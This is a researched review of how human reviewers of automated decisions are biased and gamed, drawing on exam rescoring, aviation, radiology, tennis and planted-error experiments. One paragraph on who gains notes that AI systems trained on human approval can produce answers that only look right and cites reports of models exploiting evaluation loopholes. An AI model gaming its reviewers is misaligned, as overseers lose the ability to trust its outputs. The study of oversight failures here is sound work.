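# Human Reviewers of Automated Decisions: How They Are Gamed and Biased, and What Helps

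## How people are placed over automated decisions, and who gains by swaying them

A human reviewer of automated decisions approves, corrects or rejects what a machine has proposed or sorted. Schools, courts, hospitals and online platforms all use such reviewers, sometimes because a law requires it. When a machine's decision takes effect only after a person approves it, engineers call this having a human in the loop. The reviewer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, but the machine's output can bias the reviewer's judgement, and other people can learn the reviewer's habits and exploit them.

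A school might use software to mark short exercises. A pupil answers four of five questions correctly, so the fair mark is 8 out of 10, but the software proposes 5. The exercise joins a teacher's queue behind forty others. The teacher's screen shows the answers, the proposed mark and a button to confirm it. Confirming the 5 takes one click, while finding the fair mark means reading the answers and adding up the points. If the teacher clicks, the pupil loses three points and the school's records show that a qualified person approved the mark. If the teacher adds up the points and types 8, the review has worked. If the teacher only senses that 5 is a little low and types 7, the records show a correction, but the pupil is still a point short. The marks come from an experiment with Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), though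 those teachers had no queue to clear.

### Where the person sits

The teacher in the example approves every case, so in principle the teacher can catch every error that the answers themselves reveal. In practice, reviewers catch the errors they stop to look for, and a long queue discourages stopping. Another version, which takes more work, has the person give a separate score. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a guide from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), describes this for grade 10 essays, where software gives one score and a human scorer gives another. If the scorer doesn't see the software's score, they can't simply confirm it, and a disagreement shows up as two different scores.

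Most agencies cannot afford that for every answer. Texas combines three cheaper arrangements on the STAAR, its standardised school test. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine first scores every written answer in English. It also calculates a confidence value, which estimates how closely its score matches the one a human would give. Answers with low confidence values go to human scorers, and so do unusual answers, such as those that have too few words or are in another language. The human's score then stands.

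Flagging of this kind sends human reviewers the answers that the engine scores with low confidence. The Texas Education Agency's evaluation of the 2024 tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the engine did perform badly on the answers it had flagged for low confidence, which suggests the flags are useful. But flagging never sends reviewers the answers that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence.

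Sampling covers part of that gap. Texas sends at least a quarter of answers to human scorers and uses their scores to monitor the engine, and Massachusetts has people check 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. A sample can show how well the machine scores overall and expose a fault that affects many answers. It does little for individual pupils, since human scorers never see 90% of those Massachusetts essays, and it is poor at catching rare faults. In 2025 a technical problem put wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 Massachusetts essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025). A random 10% sample would contain about 140 wrong scores among 75,000 essays, which are easy to miss among the ordinary disagreements between markers. The state learned of the problem after a teacher in Lowell noticed scores that did not fit the essays. An administrator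 there re-marked one of them from zero to six out of seven.

In an appeals system, the people affected choose which decisions a human reviews. Appeals can expose confident errors that sampling missed, but not errors that nobody complains about, and pupils seldom complain about a mark that is too high. Fees can also affect who appeals. Texas charges $50 for a rescore unless the score changes, and a rescore cannot lower a mark, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The Dallas school district submitted 5,420 tests that year, and 35% of the scores went up. At $50 each, the fees for the rest come to roughly $176,000. A principal whose pupils mostly come from low-income families thought parents there were unlikely to risk the fee themselves.

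A changed score is also weak evidence that the machine was wrong. When Texas districts sued over the scoring, Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether engine and human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". Schools filed 64,489 rescoring requests in spring 2026 and more than 13,300 reading scores rose, but humans had originally given 42% of those scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which relays reporting by the Texas Tribune. Because a rescore can only raise a mark, ordinary variation between markers will lift some marks whether a human or the machine gave the first one.

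### What goes wrong in the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, despite evidence that the machine is wrong. A reviewer who follows wrong advice commits an error of commission, as the teacher does by confirming the 5. A reviewer who misses a problem because the machine did not flag it commits an error of omission, as when a teacher lets a copied essay through because no warning appeared beside it. Either error counts as automation bias only if the reviewer had access to the contrary evidence. If the screen had hidden the pupil's answers, confirming the 5 would have been the fault of the screen's design rather than automation bias.

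Anchoring is the effect that a number or verdict seen first has on a later judgement. It explains why the teacher typed 7, but it doesn't require a machine, and a colleague's pencilled 5 could have had the same effect. The 7 was still an override, which is a reviewer's decision to depart from the machine's recommendation. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers judge independently, nor does a low rate prove that they don't, since the machine may be right most of the time.

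Rubber-stamping is approval without a check that could have led to rejection. It can come from automation bias or from the workload. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *Philosophy & Technology*) discusses reports that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war sometimes spent only seconds approving each target generated by a system called Lavender. The article argues that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, the failure should be classed as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

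### Where the concern began

The psychologist Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers of industrial plants and cockpits automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had already shown that even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, she wrote, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also did not favour making the machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

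Her deeper objection was about competence. A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The objection applies less to the teacher, who can count right answers in a minute, than to a reviewer facing a score built from more data than anyone could read.

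Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the claim about attention in experiments published in 1999, which Skitka details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that called for a response, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

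Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's (2000) account of the published paper gives these rates as 41% and 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student resisted them all. Both groups had to manage the joystick, so divided attention alone cannot explain the difference in missed events.

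The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for those without it, so the aid did its harm in the few cases where it failed, which are the cases a human monitor is there to catch. On average, the aided students underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. Those who believed the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. In a second experiment, Skitka added a crew member to share the monitoring, and the pairs made as many errors of both sorts as people working alone. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit rather than professionals with careers at stake, but Aviation Today also described simulator trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. The same pilots then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message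 alone was not enough to justify doing so.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

A wrong click does not show how the reviewer reached it, so Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, the reviewer follows the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, like the teacher who confirms the 5 without counting. In the strong form, the reviewer has attended to that evidence and follows the machine anyway, like the teacher who counts four right answers and still lets the 5 stand. The article treats the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, meaning that the reviewer gives the machine's judgement more authority than their own because it comes from a machine.

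An experimenter can observe the strong form only by knowing what the reviewer thought beforehand. The article takes its main example from a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The switch improved the estimate in 29 of those cases and overturned a correct one in the other 38.

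A sceptic can reply that an unsure expert who knows the machine has a good record is sensible to defer to it, and will sometimes be unlucky. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well placed when it matches what the machine can do, however confident the person feels. That answer relies on hindsight, since the pathologists could not know in advance which switches would turn out badly. Their stronger answer is the example of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with irregular earnings to be creditworthy and knows that the scoring system has too little data on such applicants, but still accepts its high-risk label. This officer already has a reason to doubt the machine in this particular case. The distinction also matters in practice, because a clearer screen would not help the teacher who counted, though it might help the one who did not.

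Reviewers also err by relying on the machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or override a machine's advice, typically after seeing it make a mistake, even where the machine outperforms the person. Underuse can have other causes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average did no better with them than without. Telling them to trust the AI less would have made that problem worse.

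### Who gains

These errors can happen without anyone intending them. Most forms of gaming are deliberate. Gaming means shaping a case, its timing or its presentation to fit a reviewer's known habits rather than to deserve the outcome. Evidence that reviewers have a weakness does not show that anyone exploits it. Skitka's students, for example, had a clear weakness, but nobody was trying to take advantage of it.

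The person being judged has the most obvious motive to game the review. An exam candidate might write in a style that hurried markers reward. Where people see only flagged answers, the candidate might instead write so conventionally that the software's confidence in its score stays high and no person reads the essay. Third parties can have a motive too. Someone might file false complaints against a rival's posts, hoping that an overloaded reviewer will remove the posts.

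The organisation that employs the reviewer may care more about getting decisions signed off than about having them reviewed. It can encourage sign-off by setting a fast pace, or by requiring written reasons only from reviewers who override the machine. Such pressure can also arise without the organisation planning it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them anyway because doing so lowered the professional risk of a decision.

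Unlike the others in this group, an AI system trained on human approval can game a reviewer without anyone having planned it. Training reinforces whatever output reviewers approve, so an answer that only looks right to them earns the same reward as one that is right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. This lends the idea general support, but it concerns tests of models and is only weak evidence about human reviewers.

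Gaming can be hard to tell from fair use of the rules. A Texas district that expects to win a reasonable share of its appeals has reason to send in every borderline test, whether or not it deserves a higher mark, because an appeal cannot lower a mark. A state official told one superintendent that districts typically submit only tests with a reasonable chance of changing. This kind of selection affects which tests are rescored, but the human scorer still reads the essay that the pupil wrote.

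### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show what a reviewer with limited time would do and who would profit from it, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about what reviewers want. In laboratory experiments, researchers can plant errors, meaning they insert wrong recommendations to see whether reviewers catch them. This can establish that a weakness exists, but participants seldom face a backlog or have a reputation to protect, and usually nobody is trying to fool them for gain. Field trials involve working professionals, but they cover few places and often have no agreed right answer for each case.

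Records from examinations, courts and content platforms cover many real decisions, but a pattern in them can have several causes, as with the Texas rescores. Case reports give the most direct evidence of someone steering a reviewer, but they cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is, because only cases that somebody noticed reach a court or a newspaper. Trials of remedies compare one way of reviewing with another, usually before anyone with something to gain has had time to adapt to the change.

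## What models predict about a reviewer with limited time and uneven blame

A teacher who suspects that the software's mark is wrong may still have a reason to confirm it. A teacher who wrongly changes a mark takes all the blame, but if the teacher confirms a wrong mark, part of the blame falls on the software.

### Blame and effort

Let p be the probability, as the reviewer sees it, that the machine is wrong. Let a be what a mistaken override costs the reviewer, and b what it costs to follow a wrong recommendation. Correct decisions cost nothing. An override is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Following the machine has an expected cost of pb. Overriding is the cheaper choice only if pb is greater than (1 − p)a, which rearranges to:

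p > a/(a + b)

If both mistakes are equally bad for the reviewer, the threshold is 0.5 and the reviewer chooses whichever answer seems more likely to be right. If a mistaken override is four times as bad as a mistaken approval, so that a = 4b, the threshold is 4b/5b, or 0.8. In that case, a reviewer who is 70% sure that the machine is wrong will still approve its decision.

Overriding often takes extra work too, such as writing a justification, whether or not the override is right. If e is the burden of this work, the condition becomes p > (a + e)/(a + b). With a = 4, b = 1 and e = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. With e = 1 it reaches 1, and even a reviewer who is certain that the machine is wrong gains nothing by correcting it. Requiring written reasons could then be enough to make reviewers always agree with the machine.

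In the records, this reviewer looks the same as one who trusts the machine too much. But training this reviewer to spot the machine's errors would change little, because the reviewer has already spotted them. An experimenter could tell the two apart by asking reviewers in private, before they decide, how likely the machine is to be wrong.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a fuller version in which a mistake carries an extra penalty only if it goes against the machine's advice. The penalty might come from an audit, a public backlash, or simply the way people feel losses. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a test, and a needless test and a missed illness each count as a loss of 1. Without advice, the doctor orders the test when the probability of illness is above 0.5. Now add a penalty of 2 for mistakes made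 against the machine's advice. If the machine recommends the test, the doctor skips it only when the probability of illness is no higher than 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 0.25. If the machine recommends no test, the doctor orders one only when the probability is above (1 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 2), or 0.75. When the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, the doctor follows the machine's recommendation, and nothing the doctor noticed in the examination changes the decision.

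McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the machine should sometimes give no recommendation, especially when it is least certain. The doctor then has no advice to go against, and the threshold returns to 0.5.

These predictions depend on a and b, which outsiders can rarely observe. If a hospital instead punishes doctors mainly for following bad software, b is larger than a, and the same formula predicts too many overrides.

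Professional tennis offers a partial test, although there the machine reviews the human. Since 2006, many tournaments have let players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over, but if it overturns an "out" call, the umpire must also decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision. A wrong "out" call is therefore likely to cause officials more trouble than a wrong "in" call.

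*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 tennis matches played before players could challenge calls using Hawk-Eye with 589 played afterwards. With challenges, officials mistakenly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistakenly called "out" 4.1 points less often for balls up to 20 mm inside it. Total accuracy near the line did not clearly change, so officials seem to have traded mistaken "out" calls for mistaken "in" calls. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, which weakens the comparison. But officials also changed within single matches. After a public reversal, their close calls shifted away from the kind of mistake they had just made, and shifted more if it was a mistaken "out" call. Almog and colleagues inferred from the rules of the game that one mistake is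 worse than the other, and did not measure the difference. They also cite work by Albright on bail judges, in which lenient recommendations seem to protect judges from some blame.

The override threshold applies to a reviewer who has already formed an opinion, which takes time. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share q of cases, and a check that takes effort k always reveals the truth. A reviewer who would otherwise confirm everything gains from checking only if k is less than q(b − e), where b is the blame for following a wrong recommendation and e is the effort of overriding it. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and overriding takes no effort, k must be less than a twentieth of b. As the machine improves, q falls and fewer checks are worth the reviewer's time.

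*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written financial summaries by looking up lines in company accounts. When the experimenters told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though not in the pattern their formula predicted. This result is not direct evidence about human reviewers, who also get bored.

### Why rare errors get missed

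Even a reviewer who looks at every case will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Signal detection theory explains this by distinguishing between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones and their readiness to object.

Suppose wrong cases look, on average, d′ units more suspicious than right ones, and impressions of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The number d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer objects to any case that looks more suspicious than a decision threshold t, measured from the average right case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a task of this kind, and lists poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the things that stop people noticing the relevant cues. In the theory's terms, these problems lower d′, while the rarity of wrong cases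 changes t.

The threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

t = d′/2 + ln[a(1 − q)/(bq)]/d′

ln is the natural logarithm, and a, b and q are defined as before. For a case at this threshold, the probability that the machine is wrong is a/(a + b), so the formula is the same override rule applied to a whole stream of cases.

For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 for whom both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold t is 1 if half the cases are wrong. The reviewer then misses 16% of the wrong cases and objects to 16% of the right ones. If only 5% are wrong, t rises to about 2.5, and the reviewer misses 68% of the wrong cases and objects to fewer than 1% of the right ones, even though their ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

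A careful reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should let most of the wrong cases through. Out of 1,000 cases with 50 wrong, the higher threshold produces about 40 mistakes, while a threshold of 1 would produce about 159, nearly all of them objections to cases that were fine. Uneven blame raises the share of wrong cases that this reviewer misses, to 88% when a = 4b.

Experiments on visual search support the main prediction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which a target was present about half the time with searches in which it was present much less often. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably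 change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

The most realistic evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 100 seeded items, mammograms with a known right answer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough to keep the overall cancer rate at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, with a cancer rate of 50%, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work.

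The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, since the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder for patients they believe are real. They add that a cleaner design is close to impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about baggage screening, and found that players were very bad at detecting the rarest items. The players were not trained officers, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that airport security officers also miss targets more often when they are rare, and describes the effect as stubborn.

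Adding more reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting helps only when each voter is more likely than not to be right. If three reviewers each have a 40% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least two catch it is 35%. This calculation assumes that they judge independently, but when errors are rare, all their thresholds shift in the same direction.

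Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Everyone labelled images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells, mixed with seeded items that came with feedback. When half of the seeded items were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work and raised more false alarms, as a lower threshold for calling an image cancerous should produce.

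*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 226 people classified galaxies as smooth or not smooth, using images that an AI had passed on because it was unsure. They did worse on whichever type was common. Smooth galaxies were classified correctly 79% of the time when they were rare, but 62% of the time when they made up 90% of the images. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, as students do when the answer on a multiple-choice test is "C" five times in a row.

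The difference may depend on whether people know how common each type is. The galaxy participants received neither this information nor feedback. The students in the blood cell experiment received no feedback in the main part either, but the experimenters told them the share of cancerous cells before each block. Caruso and colleagues also found that feedback after every decision makes the shift larger. They cite classification experiments without feedback in which people widened a category as its members became rarer, rather than missing more of them. The rarity effect should therefore be strongest in reviewers who know from experience or from their managers that the machine is nearly always right. Reviewers who never learn how their decisions turned out may behave differently.

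Flagging also changes how common errors are in the reviewer's queue. Pesenti and colleagues used a set of chest X-rays to test three methods of referring difficult cases to people. When the methods referred a tenth of all the images, they referred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, the rare condition. A reviewer of flagged cases may therefore see many more problems than a reviewer of a random sample, and should object more readily. Researchers could test this by giving both reviewers the same seeded items.

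These experiments mostly concern objects in pictures. A reviewer of automated decisions also sees the machine's decision, which can itself shift the threshold, and may face a type of error nobody has described in advance.

### Checking a sample

A reviewer with a long queue cannot check every case. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are wrong, and that the reviewer has time to check 200 and catches 80% of the errors in those. If the reviewer picks the 200 at random, they will include 10 wrong cases on average, and the reviewer will catch 8. If whoever submits the cases knows which 200 the reviewer will check, they can put all the wrong ones among the other 800. The reviewer will then do the same amount of work, catch no errors, and report a clean sample.

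The sender doesn't need a list of the 200 if they know that the reviewer checks only large claims, or only cases that the software flags.

Under random checks, a bad case has a 0.2 chance of selection and then a 0.8 chance of detection, so the reviewer catches it with probability 0.16. Let g be what the sender gains if a bad case gets through, and F the penalty if the reviewer catches it. Cheating pays on average if 0.84g is greater than 0.16F. To deter it, the penalty has to satisfy:

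F > (0.84/0.16)g = 5.25g

If the only consequence of detection is rejection, F is zero, and a cheater expects to gain at any checking rate below 100%, unless cheating has a downside even when undetected. Many reviews impose no penalty beyond rejection, so an applicant whose exaggerated claim fails may be no worse off than one who never made it.

The required penalty rises quickly as the reviewer checks fewer cases. With 100 random checks instead of 200, the probability of being caught halves to 0.08 and the penalty must exceed 11.5g. The 80% detection rate is also optimistic. In the signal detection example, where 5% of cases were also wrong, the reviewer caught only 32% of them. At that rate, the 200 checks would catch about three bad cases, and the penalty would have to exceed 14.6g. Deterrence can also weaken itself, because when it makes bad cases rarer, reviewers demand more evidence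 before objecting and are less likely to catch the next cheat.

Checking cases that look suspicious will often catch more errors than checking at random. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer was allowed a single look-up and checked the line with the planted error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. But nobody in that experiment was trying to make the errors look ordinary. If senders can learn what attracts suspicion, some checks have to stay random to reach the senders who have learned to avoid it.

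The arithmetic assumes that the sender weighs average gains and losses and that the reviewer can tell cheating from honest error. Reviewers often can't make that distinction. Many of the 50 wrong cases may be machine mistakes, and a penalty of five times the gain would be hard to justify for a pupil whose essay the software had overmarked.

### When people know the rule

Computer scientists call the study of the sender's side of this strategic classification. In the standard model, a decision-maker announces a rule, and applicants then change whatever the rule measures if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or money the change takes. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), applicants choose between manipulation, which raises only their score, and improvement, which takes more effort or money but makes them better qualified and tends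 to raise the score further. Each applicant picks the option with the greatest increase in the chance of acceptance, minus the effort or money it takes.

Suppose an applicant gains 1 from being accepted, loses 0.1 by cheating on an exam or 0.3 by studying for it, and will fail without doing either. Someone far below the pass mark might pass with probability 0.3 by cheating and 0.8 by studying, for an expected net gain of 0.2 from cheating and 0.5 from studying. Someone just below the mark might pass with probability 0.9 by cheating and for certain by studying, so cheating gives the larger net gain, 0.8 against 0.7. A higher pass mark could therefore move some people from cheating to studying, because the small boost from cheating would no longer be enough. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm which anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold, and that more applicants then choose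 to improve.

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show that keeping a decision rule secret to stop people from adapting to it can backfire. Applicants in their model cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students do when they study last year's admission cutoffs. The decision-maker can then no longer predict what applicants will do. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight applicants give to older rules. At γ = 0.9, that factor is 10. The result covers rules that involve no randomness.

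A decision-maker can also disclose its rule only in part. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a decision-maker who publishes a set of possible rules and privately chooses one of them. In their example, a firm announces that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. An applicant who is good at only one of these has to learn the other or take a chance. In their model, accuracy is usually highest with some ambiguity, rather than with none or the maximum. Too much discourages qualified people who would have made the effort under a clearer rule.

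Random checks fit this middle position. An agency can publish its standard and the share of cases it checks, say one in five, and keep secret only which cases it selects. Because the selection is random, the sender can't use past checks to predict the next one. How well this deters cheating depends on the sender's attitude to risk. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that applicants prepare for the worst possible rule, and a sender who thought like that would prepare every case as if the reviewer will check it. The cheat in the inspection example weighs the gain from cheating against the chance of being caught, so a one-in-five chance of a check deters that person only if the penalty is large.

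Researchers can test the models of blame and detection in a laboratory with only reviewers, by changing how burdensome an override is or what share of cases are wrong. Adaptation by senders is harder to test because it requires people with something to gain and enough time to learn. The clearest sign would come from auditing a random sample of all an agency's cases before and after a change in what reviewers check. If wrong cases became more common among those that reviewers had stopped checking, while the machine and the mix of cases stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that senders had noticed the change.

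## Experiments in which the machine's advice was wrong on purpose

Measuring how often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes requires knowing which of its outputs are mistakes. In everyday work people often disagree about that, as they did over the Texas rescores. Planting errors avoids the problem, because the experimenters know the right answer to each case and choose which recommendations are wrong.

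How much harm a planted error seems to do depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 25 points lower than with correct advice, but only 10 points lower than with no advice. The other 15 points are the benefit they would have gained from correct advice. To learn whether the same wrong advice from a colleague would have misled them just as badly, an experimenter also has to give some participants that advice under a human's name.

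### Wrong diagnoses for trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians were given error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three other physicians marked the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

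The physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians' top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages probably understate how much a wrong suggestion affected a physician who read it. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the raw gap of 11.6 points across six cases would be about 23 points on those three. Many physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

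The course did not make the physicians immune to wrong suggestions, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the second group did not get. The team's next trial, in 2026, added a behavioural nudge.

Zwaan and colleagues made a more basic objection in a reply to the trial, arguing that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If they are right, a misleading note from a colleague might have done as much damage as ChatGPT did, and the result would be weak evidence about machines in particular. We can't tell from this trial, because nobody in it received the same errors from a person.

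### The same mark from a colleague

In the experiment with Greek teachers, Goulas and colleagues made the missing comparison by randomly assigning 1,339 teachers to one of four versions of a marking task. Every teacher saw a pupil's exercise in their own subject with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that an algorithmic grading system had given the mark, and others that a colleague had. In two versions the pupil deserved an 8, as in the opening example, so the 5 was too harsh. In the other two the pupil had one of five answers right and deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers had a list of which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject.

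The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one. A teacher who confirmed the 5 was three points off. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an algorithm. When it was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

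The raw difference for harsh marks is therefore 0.20 points, or 14% of the colleague's 1.38, but the paper's headline figure is 22%, which comes from a regression. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but one group may still happen to get more strict markers or more maths teachers, and the regression corrects for this. When Goulas and colleagues compared teachers within the same subject and county, the estimated difference rose to 0.26. When they also adjusted for factors such as age, experience and leniency in marking an earlier exercise, it rose to 0.30, which is 22% of 1.38. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50, or roughly 8% to 36%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

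In the experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, teachers who believed they were checking a colleague's mark still left much of the error in place. Their marks fell an average of 1.38 points short of the correct 8. If every teacher had either confirmed the suggested 5 or given the full 8, that gap would mean that 46% had confirmed the 5, compared with 53% when the mark was labelled as the algorithm's. Most of the remaining error therefore occurred under either label, and the algorithm's label added a little more only when the suggested mark was too harsh. Even the error under the colleague's label can't all be attributed to the wrong suggestion, because no group marked the exercise without one, and some teachers may have thought that four right answers out of five deserved a 7.

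The result for lenient marks is less certain than it looks, because its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But Goulas and colleagues directly tested whether the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones, and report that it did.

The teachers deferred to the algorithm even though they thought less of it than of the colleague. After marking, they rated the source of the proposed mark for ability, fairness, responsibility, good intentions and how well they understood its reasoning. The algorithm's ratings were well below the colleague's, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The gap in ratings for ability was smaller when the mark was harsh, perhaps because people take strictness as a sign of competence.

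Goulas and colleagues nonetheless conclude that perceived ability explains most of the extra deference to harsh marks. They use mediation analysis, which multiplies the label's effect on the ability rating by the rating's relation to the remaining error. If the algorithm's label lowers the rating, and teachers who give higher ratings correct less of the error, the product should be negative, and the label should have made teachers correct more. The paper reports a positive product, so its explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings. The researchers call the analysis suggestive because the teachers rated ability only after seeing where the mark came from.

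It is still unclear why the teachers deferred more to a source they rated lower. The model of uneven blame showed that a reviewer can follow a machine without thinking highly of it, but that model depends on someone assigning blame, and in this experiment no pupil received the mark and no head teacher saw it.

An education authority that wanted to keep marks low could exploit this asymmetry by setting its software to mark strictly and relying on teachers to correct less of the strictness than they would in a colleague's marks. The experiment offers no evidence that any authority has done this.

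### When a correction takes extra work

The teachers corrected a mark by typing a number, which took about as much effort as confirming it. In many real systems, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. The model in the previous section predicts that this extra work will make reviewers let more errors through, even when they suspect a mistake.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States, hired through the online platform Prolific, check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that an AI had supposedly found in it for a given year and type of emissions, and participants judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written all the suggested figures themselves, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of table. Each participant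 checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions last. The researchers scored only the other seven, of which four were wrong.

Half of the participants could reject a suggested figure with a click, while the rest also had to enter the correct one. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones, as the model predicts. They also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A second analysis, adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics, found no difference in accuracy.

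So the extra work made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the objection was justified. In signal detection terms, it raised their threshold for objecting. Mistaken objections may also have dropped because someone who has to find the correct figure in the table will sometimes discover that the AI's figure was right.

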